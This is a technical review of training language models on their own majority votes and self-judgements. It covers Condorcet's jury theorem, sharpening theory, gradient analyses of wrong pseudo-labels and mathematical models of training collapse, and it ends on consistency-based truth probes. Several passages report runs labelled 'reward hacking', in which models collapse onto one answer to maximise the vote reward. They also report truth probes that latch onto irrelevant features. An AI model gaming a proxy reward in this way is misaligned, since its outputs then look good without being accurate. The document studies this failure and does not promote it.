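The Marquis de Condorcet studied the reliability of such votes in 1785. His jury theorem concerns $n$ voters who choose between two options, each independently right with probability $p$. For odd $n$, the majority is right with probability

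$$P_n = \sum_{m > n/2} \binom{n}{m}\, p^m (1-p)^{n-m}$$

If each juror's probability $p$ of being right is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 as the jury grows, and if $p$ is below one half, it falls towards 0. With $p = 0.6$, a jury of 11 is right 75% of the time and a jury of 101 about 98%. With $p = 0.4$, they are right 25% and 2% of the time. In a large jury with more than two options, the right one needs only more votes than any other, not half of them.

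Samples from one model meet the independence condition on a single question, since the model draws each one afresh. But the theorem also needs the right answer to be the favourite, and a model's average accuracy doesn't tell anyone on how many questions that holds. Here are three models with the same average accuracy on questions with two possible answers:

| Chance that a sample is right | Accuracy before | Accuracy after full concentration |
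|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 60% | 100% |
| 100% on six questions in ten, 0% on the rest | 60% | 60% |
| 90% on half the questions, 30% on the other half | 60% | 50% |

The analogy with a jury also fails after the first vote, because Condorcet's voters judge independently, while each training update makes the model more likely to repeat the answer that won the previous vote. If an answer's share of the votes rises from 0.40 to 0.93 this way, the later votes add no evidence that it is right.

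Trained models have done better than this account predicts. He and colleagues took up to 1,024 samples per question from two untrained models and compared the majority vote with the average accuracy of single responses after majority-vote training:

| Model | Vote of 32, untrained | Vote of 1,024, untrained | Single responses, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 38.4% | 37.3% | 48.9% |
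| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.2% | 50.8% | 68.1% |

The paper lists AIME 2024 as the source of the questions, but the trained scores are identical to those Zuo and colleagues report for AMC, so AMC is the likelier source. Condorcet's theorem would explain the 1.5B model's small decline between 32 and 1,024 samples if the right answer is a close second to a wrong one on some questions, because a vote over a few samples sometimes picks the right answer by luck and a vote over many almost never does.

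The trained models beat the vote of 1,024 by 12 and 17 points. This couldn't have happened if training had only made the initially most common answer to each question more common. Training on some questions may have changed the most common answer to others, or the models may have learned to present their answers in a form that the grader accepts.

### Twenty-five problems, one at a time

To study each question without interference from others, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 random MATH-500 problems for 100 rounds, with eight responses per round. They then checked whether the model's greedy answer, produced by always choosing the most likely next token, was right.

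The model's greedy answer changed between right and wrong on only 3 of the 25 problems. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its initial answer, whether or not that answer was right. On two of the three, the greedy answer went from wrong to right, and the response with the highest reward was usually right. On the third, the highest-reward response alternated between right and wrong, and the greedy answer went from right to wrong.

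This experiment used the average log-probability of a response as the reward, so it doesn't test Theorem 1 directly. He et al. sketch a similar proof for other rewards, but it relies on the claim that a more probable response always gets a higher reward, which is true of sequence probability but not of the average. For example, a 50-token response with a probability of 0.9 per token is about 150 times as probable as a 200-token response at 0.95 per token, but the longer response has the higher average. The proof sketch therefore doesn't explain the result on 22 of 25 problems, which is an observation about one small model and one reward.

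### What a model can gain from its own judgement

A model that trains on its own outputs receives no new information about the world, so it isn't obvious why it should improve. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, offer a computational explanation. A language model can easily calculate the probability of a given response, but finding its most probable response is intractable in the worst case. The model may therefore rarely produce the response that is best by its own standard. The paper calls training towards such responses "sharpening".

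Their theory uses the log-probability of the whole response under the starting model as the reward. If $y^*(x)$ is the most probable response to $x$, a trained model $\hat\pi$ counts as $(\epsilon, \delta)$-sharpened when

$$\Pr_x\big[\hat\pi(y^*(x) \mid x) \ge 1 - \delta\big] \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the model gives its original favourite response at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of questions.

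One way to get there is to sample $N$ responses to each question, keep the most probable one and fine-tune the model on the results. For this to work, the favourite has to turn up among the samples. If it has a probability of 0.01, the chance of seeing it is 63% with 100 samples and 95% with 300. The difficulty over a set of questions depends on the coverage coefficient

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

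Huang and colleagues prove that the number of samples this method needs grows in proportion to $C_{\mathrm{cov}}/\epsilon^2$. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method that only samples responses and uses their probabilities can succeed with far fewer samples when $\delta$ is constant and the number of samples per question is fixed in advance. Methods that explore unusual responses can avoid the dependence on coverage, but only under further assumptions about the model.

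The coefficient $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ can be very large for long responses. If the most probable response has 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, the coefficient exceeds a billion. A relaxed version of the theory also allows responses nearly as probable as the top one, which reduces the requirement.

The most probable response can also end in a different answer from the one that wins a majority vote. Suppose a model has nine possible responses that end in 24, each with a probability of 0.05, and one that ends in 18, with a probability of 0.20. A vote would pick 24, by 0.45 to 0.20, but the most probable single response ends in 18. The theorems guarantee only that training reaches the answer the model already favours, which may be wrong.

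Huang and colleagues tested whether the responses a model finds most probable are also more accurate. They took 50 responses per question from several models from 2024 and earlier, and chose the most probable one. This beat an ordinary random sample for every combination of model and task, but beat greedy decoding for only some. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy sometimes fell as the number of samples grew, because the model was too weak for its probabilities to be a useful guide. With GPT-3.5 on school maths problems, the method picked short responses that skipped the reasoning. Choosing by majority vote generally gave larger gains.

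They then fine-tuned two models on the selected responses. Accuracy on the MATH problems rose by a relative 19% for Phi-3.5-Mini and 9% for Mistral-7B compared with the original models' greedy answers, although the Mistral-7B figure varied widely between runs. On school maths problems, Phi-3.5-Mini gained only 2%. These estimates are favourable because the researchers chose combinations that had already done well without training and reported the best point of each run.

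### Where the gain stops

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model could gain from its own judgement before any training takes place. The model generates responses and then scores them, and the researchers keep those with high scores. The generation–verification gap is the accuracy of the responses they keep minus the accuracy of all responses:

$$\mathrm{gap}(f) = J(f_{\text{kept}}) - J(f)$$

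Suppose a model gives 100 responses to a question and 40 are right. If it approves 32 of the right responses and 24 of the wrong ones, the accuracy among approved responses is 32/56, or 57%. The gap between this and the overall accuracy of 40% is 17 points. If the model approved right and wrong responses at the same rate, the gap would be zero.

The same definition works for majority voting, where "approved" means matching the vote. The approved responses to a question are all right if the majority answer is right and all wrong otherwise, so the gap averaged over a test is maj@k minus avg@k. In the earlier example with a share of 0.40, the gap is +0.60 if the majority answer is right and −0.35 if it is wrong. After three updates, these values have shrunk to +0.07 and −0.04. When all responses agree, they all match the vote, so the gap is zero whether the answer is right or wrong.

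Song and colleagues asked models to judge their own responses directly instead of voting. Three of their results indicate where such judgement helps:

- On trivia questions, Qwen2 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters were right 14% to 41% of the time, but the gap was below one point for all of them. Checking a fact requires the same knowledge as recalling it.
- On 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles, which are easier to check than to solve, Qwen2-72B was right 9% of the time and had a gap of 17 points. The smaller Qwen2 models had gaps near zero, so they apparently couldn't carry out even the easy check.
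- On school maths problems, repeated training closed the gap almost entirely within two or three rounds. This took about as long for a 72B model as for a 7B model.

In the last experiment, the 7B and 14B models gained more in the first round than their gap allowed. Song and colleagues traced the excess to answer format. Before training, many answers were right but not in the required form, and this formatting problem disappeared after one round. Majority-vote training beat the untrained models' votes by 12 and 17 points, and a similar effect could account for part of those gains.

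### New knowledge or easier access?

The one-question formula multiplies probabilities the model already has. An answer with zero probability therefore stays at zero probability, and a rare right answer becomes rarer if it isn't the model's most likely answer. Average accuracy can rise as a result, even while the range of questions the model can solve shrinks.

The two questions in the first table illustrate this. The right answer starts as the majority answer to the first question, with probability 0.40, and as the runner-up on the second, with probability 0.35. Three updates raise average accuracy across both questions from 37.5% to 49%. But pass@16 falls from 99.9% to 74%, because the model now rarely gives the right answer to the second question.

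Song and colleagues found this pattern when they trained Qwen1.5-7B repeatedly on its own judgements. With each round, pass@k rose for small $k$ and fell for large $k$. They suggest the model discarded right answers it rarely gave because it couldn't recognise them. Pass@32 also fell in one of the confidence-trained programming runs described earlier. Both results fit the view that sharpening makes some of a model's existing knowledge easier to sample and some harder.

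He and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion from the models that beat their own initial vote, writing that training lets a model solve a broader range of problems. But a model can beat its initial vote without solving any new problem, if right answers that used to be its second most common become its most common. To show that the range had grown, they would need to find questions that the trained model answers correctly and the untrained one gets wrong in every one of a very large number of samples. Their comparison gives the untrained models' majority votes but not their pass@k. Even that test would need open-ended questions, since 50 random guesses on a four-option question would almost certainly include the right answer.

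## When do wrong labels cancel across questions, and when do they spread?

Training on one question changes a model's answers to others, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. Wrong pseudo-labels do little harm if they push the parameters in different directions, since their effects mostly cancel, but the effects add up if many push the same way. In measurements from early training, the errors of majority votes cancel almost completely. Longer runs on many questions still collapse. In a mathematical model, errors that cancel at first can come to share a direction, which may explain why.

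### How training on one question affects another

Each GRPO step samples responses to a batch of $B$ questions. Let $g_i$ be the gradient for question $i$, which is the sum of its responses' gradients, each multiplied by that response's advantage. The step moves the parameters along

$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i$$

With a small step size $\eta$, the log-probability of a response $y$ to a question $x$ changes by about

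$$\eta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\cdot\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i$$

If $x$ is in the batch, its own gradient is one of the $B$ terms. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) measured how much that term matters. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a step along a question's own gradient changed the output for that question only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as a step along another question's gradient. A question's own gradient therefore accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output in batches of 64 or 128, and for 3% to 30% in batches of eight, depending on the model.

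A wrong label can thus have little effect on its own question, and training on it can even improve the answers to others. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on six MATH-500 problems, one at a time, using average log-probability as the reward. They chose problems where the response with the highest reward was usually wrong. During training, the model's greedy answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. But those two problems weren't a random sample. The model had also switched to the right answer on both when it trained on them directly, so a small change in the parameters may have been enough to correct them.

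In a larger test, they selected 32 DAPO questions on which the base model's majority answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of its samples. After 100 steps of majority-vote training, the majority answer was still wrong on all 32, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC had risen. Some of that gain may come from better formatting, which a model can learn even from wrong labels.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

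Wilson and colleagues compared the majority-vote update with the gold update, which is what gold labels would have produced from the same responses. The two differ only because of questions where the majority answer is wrong. The paper splits the majority-vote update into two parts:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-b)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp$$

The number $b$ is the shrinkage, the share of the gold update that the vote fails to deliver. The vector $E_\perp$ is at right angles to the gold update, and its relative size $R = \|E_\perp\|/\|G_{\text{gold}}\|$ is the misdirection. The cosine between the two updates, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle, is

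$$\cos(G_{\text{vote}}, G_{\text{gold}}) = \frac{1-b}{\sqrt{(1-b)^2 + R^2}}$$

If the gold update moves the parameters 10 units north and the majority-vote update moves them 9 units north and 3 east, the shrinkage is 0.1, the misdirection is 0.3 and the cosine is 0.95. Shrinkage acts much like a smaller step size, while misdirection changes what the model learns.

Two gold updates from different questions also differ, so a cosine below 1 doesn't prove that votes mislead the model. Wilson and colleagues correct for this as follows.

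1. Split the questions at random into two halves.
2. Compute the cosine $X$ between the vote update on one half and the gold update on the other.
3. Compute the cosine $Y$ between the gold updates on the two halves, and the cosine $Z$ between the vote updates on the two halves.
4. Divide $X$ by $\sqrt{YZ}$.

Differences between questions lower all three cosines, and the division removes their effect. The result estimates what the cosine would be with unlimited questions. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it is $0.360/\sqrt{0.371 \times 0.352} \approx 1.00$.

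| Model | Gold with gold | Vote with gold | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

The corrected cosine is an estimate, so it can exceed 1 even though a true cosine can't. It equals 1 within the margin of error on all five models, but that margin is wide for the Llama models. The lower limit of 0.921 there allows an angle of up to 23 degrees between the two updates, compared with 9 degrees for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

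These figures leave out questions on which all responses had the same gold reward, since those contribute nothing to the gold update. For Qwen3-4B-Base, that removed 92 of 256 questions, and the paper's other counts imply that the model got nearly all of them wrong on every attempt. When the responses to such a question disagree, majority voting still rewards a wrong answer. When Wilson and colleagues included all 256 questions, the corrected cosine was 0.985, still within error of 1, but the misdirection in the actual batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The errors on questions beyond the model's ability therefore seem to cancel on average, but they add considerable noise to each step.

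### Why errors can cancel

A hundred steps of equal length in unrelated directions typically end about ten step-lengths from where they started. A hundred steps in the same direction end a hundred step-lengths away. Gradients add up in the same way. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of questions with a wrong majority answer, $s_e$ and $s_g$ the typical sizes of one question's error and gold gradient, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ the average alignment between the errors, or the gold gradients, of two different questions. Wilson and colleagues show that

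$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}$$

Suppose 40% of majority answers are wrong, errors are as large as gold gradients, and $\rho_g = 0.02$. The table compares unrelated errors ($\rho_e = 0$) with shared errors that align with each other as closely as the gold gradients do ($\rho_e = 0.02$).

| Questions per batch | Misdirection with unrelated errors | Misdirection with shared errors |
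|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 256 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 4,096 | 0.07 | 0.40 |

An alignment of 0.02 is too weak to notice between two questions, but it dominates the sum over thousands. A larger batch can make the misdirection arbitrarily small if the errors are unrelated, but if they are shared, the misdirection in this example stays at least 0.40 however large the batch is.

On Qwen3-4B-Base, the gold gradients had an average alignment of 0.022 on questions where the majority was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. On the wrong-majority questions, the majority-vote errors had an alignment of 0.0002, compared with 0.0007 for random rewards, so the errors had no detectable direction in common.

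As a result, the other questions in a batch can outweigh a wrong label even on the question it belongs to. In the first training batch, 76 of the questions that Wilson and colleagues included had a wrong majority answer. They calculated that the majority-vote update would still raise expected accuracy on 82% of these, because the gradients from other questions pushed the model towards the right answers almost exactly as strongly as they would have with gold labels.

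### Random flips and a shared rule

The clearest evidence that the pattern of errors matters more than their number comes from a controlled comparison. Suppose each gold reward $r$, which is 0 or 1, has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being flipped. Its expected value is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon\,(1-r) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon$$

GRPO subtracts the average reward for the question, which removes the constant term $\varepsilon$. If it does not also divide the advantages by their standard deviation, the expected update is $(1-2\varepsilon)\,G_{\text{gold}}$. With 20% of the rewards flipped, the expected update points in the same direction as $G_{\text{gold}}$ and is 60% as long. With 50% flipped, the labels carry no information and the expected update is zero.

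Wilson and colleagues randomly flipped the rewards for a share of responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They then flipped the same share by a rule that marked the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect responses right. The table also shows some label-free rewards on the same responses.

| Reward | Share that differs from gold | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 9.8% | 1.003 |
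| Random flips | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Random flips | 30.8% | 1.036 |
| Length rule | 9.7% | 0.773 |
| Length rule | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Length rule | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Answer with the most self-certainty | 23.3% | 0.975 |
| Self-certainty of each response | – | 0.902 |

When the length rule flips 20% of the rewards, the update is at an angle of 73 degrees to the gold update. At 31%, the angle is slightly more than 90 degrees. The rule is an extreme case, because the researchers used the gold labels to choose which responses to flip. But rewards that favour one kind of response on every question have a milder form of the same weakness. Self-certainty's corrected cosine was only 0.536 on Qwen2.5-7B. Response length accounted for most of that shortfall, but on the two Llama models the cosine stayed at 0.76 and 0.79 after a correction for length. This fits the earlier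 finding that models trained on confidence peak sooner than models trained on votes.

Errors that are specific to each question also do little harm over a whole training run. In Rahman and colleagues' wrong-label experiments, test accuracy barely changed in most settings with up to 30% of the labels wrong. But we can learn little about shared errors from such results. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) points out that most earlier work on faulty rewards treated the errors as random flips. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) applies the distinction between random and systematic errors to 58 studies, including some of label-free rewards.

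### Twenty steps of training

Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice from the same starting point, once on majority votes and once on gold labels. Both runs used the same 256 questions at each step, with 16 responses per question.

They tested the models on the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, almost none of which were in the training data. The untrained model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, or 20%. Resampling alone would have changed about 7%. Of the 68 majority answers that were right before training, only three became wrong.

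These repairs help explain how a trained model can beat its own initial vote, which the one-question account of sharpening rules out. Better formatting may also have contributed. At the first step, the grader couldn't read an answer in a third of the responses, and by step 8 of the gold-label run this had fallen to 16%. Unreadable responses weren't counted in the vote, so making them readable could have changed which answer won.

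Gold labels still produced a better model than majority votes. On all of MATH-500, training with gold labels raised maj@64 from 0.747 to 0.845, while training with votes raised it to 0.772, about a quarter of that gain. The mean accuracy of single responses differed much less, rising by 26 points with gold labels and 24 with votes.

Increasing the batch to 512 questions didn't clearly close the gap between gold labels and majority vote, so noise within each step is unlikely to be the main cause. The gap also doesn't look like chance. At step 10, two gold-label runs averaged 0.590 in maj@64 on the hardest problems, and two majority-vote runs averaged 0.541. The paper calls gold's advantage at this point weaker than the spread between runs, but by its own figures, runs with the same reward differ by at most 0.010. Two runs per reward are too few for a precise estimate of the gap.

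The measurements also have gaps:

- The runs lasted only 26 steps and used a single model from the Qwen family, which sometimes improves even when rewards have nothing to do with correctness.
- At step 10, gold updates on different questions agreed so little with one another that the researchers couldn't report a corrected cosine. They have no explanation for this.
- During the majority-vote run, the gap between the vote reward and actual accuracy grew from 9 to 15 points. It stayed at 9 or 10 points in the gold-label run.
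- After step 15, the entropy of the majority-vote run rose sharply, and the researchers didn't study that stage.

Between steps 3 and 11, errors from two different steps pointed in slightly similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.400 for gold updates. The errors therefore accumulated slightly faster than unrelated ones would, though much more slowly than the gold signal.

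Labels from a fixed model would not have solved the problem. At step 20, the untrained model's majority answers were right on 33% of the questions, close to the current model's 35%. But they would have produced only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for the current model's votes.

### More questions can make training less stable

If errors cancel across questions, a more varied training set should make majority voting safer. He and colleagues found the opposite. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO, with 32 questions per step and 600 steps in every run. Smaller subsets therefore came up more often:

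| Questions in the set | Average times the model saw each one | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 38 | Reward hacking |
| 2,048 | 9 | Reward hacking |
| 8,192 | 2 | Reward hacking |
| 16,384 | 1 | Reward hacking |

They repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds. The runs with 32 questions never collapsed, and the runs with 512 always did.

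He and colleagues suggest that a model can overfit to a few questions without changing much elsewhere, whereas many questions force a broader change. They report that the KL divergence from the original model reached only 0.057 with 32 questions and about twice that with 512. This describes the difference but doesn't explain why the outcome changes somewhere between 128 and 512 questions.

The small runs may have been stable partly because GRPO gets no training signal from unanimous votes. With 32 questions, the votes soon became nearly unanimous, so most of the 600 steps may have changed the model very little. With thousands of questions, many would still have split votes at the end.

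### How a shared push grows

Ding (2026) models this idea mathematically in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*. Each question has two possible answers, + and −. The log-odds of + are $z$, so its probability is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The model answers each question three times and trains on the majority vote.

A response of + wins the vote unless both other responses are −, which has probability $(1-p)^2$. A response of − wins unless both others are +, which has probability $p^2$. The difference between the two chances of winning is $p^2 - (1-p)^2 = 2p-1$. The average push on $z$, which Ding calls the drift, is

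$$F(z) = p\,(1-p)\,(2p-1)$$

The drift has the same sign as $z$, so it moves each question towards the answer that is already more likely. It is strongest at $z \approx 1.32$, where $p$ is 79%, and weakens beyond that because a nearly certain answer has little room to change.

The next step is to connect the questions. In a set of $N$ questions, the log-odds for question $i$ are

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

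where $u_i$ affects only that question, $v$ affects every question and $\lambda$ is the strength of the coupling. In a language model, $v$ might stand for a preference for a particular number or format. On average, $z_i$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}\,F(z_i) + \eta\,\lambda^2\,\langle F\rangle$$

where $\langle F\rangle$ is the average drift over all questions. Each $u_i$ changes only when its own question comes up, so the first term shrinks as the set grows. The shared parameter changes at every step, so the second doesn't.

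Suppose half the questions start at $z = 0.5$ and half at $z = -0.5$. Their drifts cancel, so $v$ doesn't change. If chance then shifts every question by 0.1 towards +, the two groups move to 0.6 and −0.4, where their drifts are 0.067 and −0.047. The average drift is positive, so the shift grows. If the questions had started at 2 and −2, the same shift would give drifts of 0.076 and −0.084, and it would shrink. A shared shift grows only where the size of the drift increases with confidence, which is at $|z|$ below 1.32.

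Whether the model collapses depends on a race. While the questions are undecided, the shared push $w$ grows, but each question is also becoming more confident. If $a$ is the distance of the log-odds from zero, then

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \eta\lambda^2 F'(a)\,w, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}\,F(a)$$

Dividing the first equation by the second and adding up the growth until $a$ reaches 1.32 gives the logarithm of the factor by which the push grows:

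$$\Lambda = \lambda^2 N \ln\frac{F_{\max}}{F(a)}$$

With more questions, sharpening is slower, so the push has more time to grow. In Ding's simulations, collapse became likely when $\Lambda$ exceeded about 2.6, which corresponds to growth by a factor of 13.

With a starting value of 0.5 and a coupling of 0.1, $F(a) = 0.0576$ and $F_{\max} = 0.0962$, so the logarithm is 0.514. The critical number of questions is

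$$N_c = \frac{2.6}{0.1^2 \times 0.514} \approx 506$$

In simulations with these settings, the transition occurred at 536. Accuracy stayed close to its initial 80% below that value. Above it, all questions ended with the same answer, accuracy fell to 50%, and the majority-vote reward approached its maximum.

The figure of 506 illustrates the mathematical model and isn't a prediction for a language model. It happens to be close to the size at which the runs by He and colleagues began to fail, but nobody has measured the coupling in their model. A coupling of 0.2 would give 126 questions instead. The critical number also depends heavily on initial confidence. In the simulations, it rose from 189 to 8,740 as the starting value rose from 0.15 to 1.1, and questions that all started above 1.32 never collapsed.

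Ding considers a second kind of coupling, in which becoming more confident about one question makes the model more confident in its current answers to others. This speeds up sharpening and leaves the shared push less time to grow. If this coupling is strong enough, no number of questions causes collapse.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) starts from similar premises but reaches the stronger conclusion that majority voting with shared parameters inevitably drives a model towards giving the same answer to every input. The stable runs on 32 and 128 questions show that this need not happen within a practical training run. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) also treats majority-vote training as a race, but between the leading answers to a question, and proposes a way to predict before training which questions have an undecided outcome.

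### Tests on a small network

Ding tested the theory on small Transformers, using the task of deciding whether the first three digits of a six-digit input had a larger sum than the last three. Ding first trained the models briefly on correct labels, which brought them to 82% to 92% accuracy, and then on their own majority votes.

The strongest evidence comes from changing the network's structure. In one version, the output was the network's score for the input minus its score with the two halves swapped. A change that raises every score equally cancels in the subtraction, so training this version creates almost no shared push towards one answer. None of its 168 runs collapsed. Ding then added a shared bias to the output. When a training step affected other questions through this bias at least as strongly as it affected its own question, 335 of 336 runs collapsed.

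An ordinary version of the network also became less stable with more questions. With one set of starting parameters, none of six runs collapsed on 16 questions and all six collapsed on 512 or more.

The theory was much less accurate at predicting individual outcomes. Ding measured each network before majority-vote training and used simulations to predict whether it would collapse. The predictions matched the majority outcome in 71% of 154 combinations of network, settings and number of questions, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. The simulations ranked the runs well by risk, with an AUROC of 0.87, but mostly because they separated the version without a shared push from the rest.

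The theory wrongly predicted stability in 43 combinations and wrongly predicted collapse in one. For one confident network, it predicted zero growth in the shared push, yet 17 of the network's 42 runs collapsed. The errors arose partly because the theory assumes that the coupling between questions stays fixed, when it actually changes as a network learns. But the coupling changed little in the ordinary networks, so their unexpected collapses need another explanation.

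A model can collapse even when its answers stay varied. Ding added a reward for keeping + and − equally common across each batch. At the theoretically recommended strength, none of 24 runs ended with the network giving every question the same answer, but accuracy still fell to about 50% because the network had learned another rule, unrelated to the task.

Ding's theory also predicts that sampling more responses per question makes collapse less likely, but He and colleagues seemed to find the opposite with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Runs with 16 and 32 responses per question collapsed within 220 and 180 steps, respectively, while runs with eight or fewer stayed stable for a full pass through the data. The comparison is imperfect because Ding predicts whether a run will collapse, while He and colleagues measured how soon it did.

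### Can both accounts be right?

Wilson and colleagues describe single updates early in training, while Ding describes growth over many updates, so their main results are compatible. In Ding's model, errors also cancel at first if the wrong majority answers are split evenly between + and −. Once a push towards + has grown, + wins the vote on more questions where − is right, and the opposite mistake becomes rarer. The errors then share a direction, so finding none at step 20 doesn't rule one out at step 500.

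Wilson and colleagues' runs also ended before collapse would normally appear. Their 26 steps covered about 6,700 questions. In Shafayat and colleagues' long DAPO run, accuracy peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 questions and collapsed later.

The small alignment between errors at different steps wouldn't produce a collapse by itself. If the average cosine stayed at 0.03 for errors and 0.40 for gold updates, and the sizes of both stayed the same, the ratio of accumulated error to accumulated gold signal would fall over a long run to about $\sqrt{0.03/0.40}$, or 27%, of its single-step value. For errors to dominate, they would have to become more alike, or the gold updates less alike.

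The two accounts disagree about repeated questions. Wilson and colleagues expect errors to accumulate when a model sees the same questions many times, so they recommend fresh and varied ones. In Ding's model, a small set is safe because its questions soon settle, while a steady supply of undecided questions lets the shared push keep growing. The dataset-size experiment favours Ding, since training on 32 questions remained stable after 600 repetitions of each, while training on 16,384 failed after about one. But He and colleagues measured rewards and accuracy, not gradients, so their results don't show that shared errors caused the failures.

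Ding didn't test any pretrained language model, but suggests measuring the drift and the couplings in a small one to see whether they predict the dataset size at which it fails. Tracking the gradients through an actual collapse would be more decisive. Researchers could train one language model on its majority votes with 32, 128, 512 and 16,384 questions, keeping the batch size and the number of steps fixed. At regular intervals, they would use gold labels, only for measurement, to check how closely the errors on different questions align. If Ding is right, the alignment should start near zero and rise before accuracy falls, but only in the larger sets.

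Rising alignment could still be a symptom of collapse rather than its cause. To test this, the researchers could restart the run shortly before accuracy falls and remove the shared direction from every later update. In a control run, they would remove a random direction of the same size. If only the first run stayed accurate, shared errors would be the likely cause. If both collapsed, they would need to check whether another shared direction had replaced the one they removed, as happened in Ding's small network. If the model collapsed while its errors remained unrelated, neither account would explain it.

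## Is logical consistency between answers a safer target?

A model can't pass a test of logical consistency just by giving the same answer to every question, so training for consistency avoids some failures that training for agreement rewards. But false answers can be consistent with each other, and making answers more consistent doesn't reliably make them more accurate.

Suppose a model is sampled sixteen times on each of two questions, "Is 91 a prime number?" and "Does 91 have a divisor other than 1 and itself?", and answers "yes" every time. A majority-vote reward gives every response the maximum. But the two answers contradict each other, so a check that compares them finds an error without a gold label, though it doesn't show which answer is wrong. If the model answers "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, it passes the check even though both answers are false, since 91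 is 7 × 13.

Ten such pairs of questions can be answered yes or no in 1,048,576 ways. The check rules out all but 1,024 of these, so a model can't pass by answering "yes" to everything. Only one of the remaining 1,024 is entirely correct, and another has every answer wrong.

### Looking for truth inside a model

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, applied this idea to a model's activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes a text. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the activations for both. It then subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, which reduces the effect of the last word itself.

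A probe, which is a simple formula with adjustable weights, converts the activations into probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that the two texts are true. Training the probe minimises the average over all questions of

$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25. The loss is zero for both 1 and 0 and the reverse, 0 and 1. Training changes only the probe, not the language model.

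Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of the questions correctly. The models' output probabilities, adjusted so that both answers came up equally often, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on gold labels gave 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models weren't affected, but the output accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the activations still carried information that the output no longer reflected.

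The loss is the same for a probe for truth and a probe for falsehood, because swapping $p^+$ and $p^-$ doesn't change its value. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used gold labels to pick whichever interpretation of the probe's output was more accurate, though they also describe a way to choose without labels in principle.

### Other features with the same structure

CCS assumes that few features other than truth are consistent under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that this assumption is false. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, let $h$ be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if not. A probe that outputs $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ makes both terms of the loss zero, because the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is zero. A probe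 for even letter counts therefore scores as well as a perfect probe for truth.

The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe. The activations may not contain the letter count in a form that a simple formula can extract. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested which features CCS finds in practice, using film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

In the first test, the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS then classified reviews as positive or negative with 50% accuracy, which is chance. Of 50 probes that differed only in their starting weights, many detected the added word perfectly. In a more realistic test, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's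 sentiment. On an instruct version of another model, the researchers got a similarly clear result only by repeating the opinion several times.

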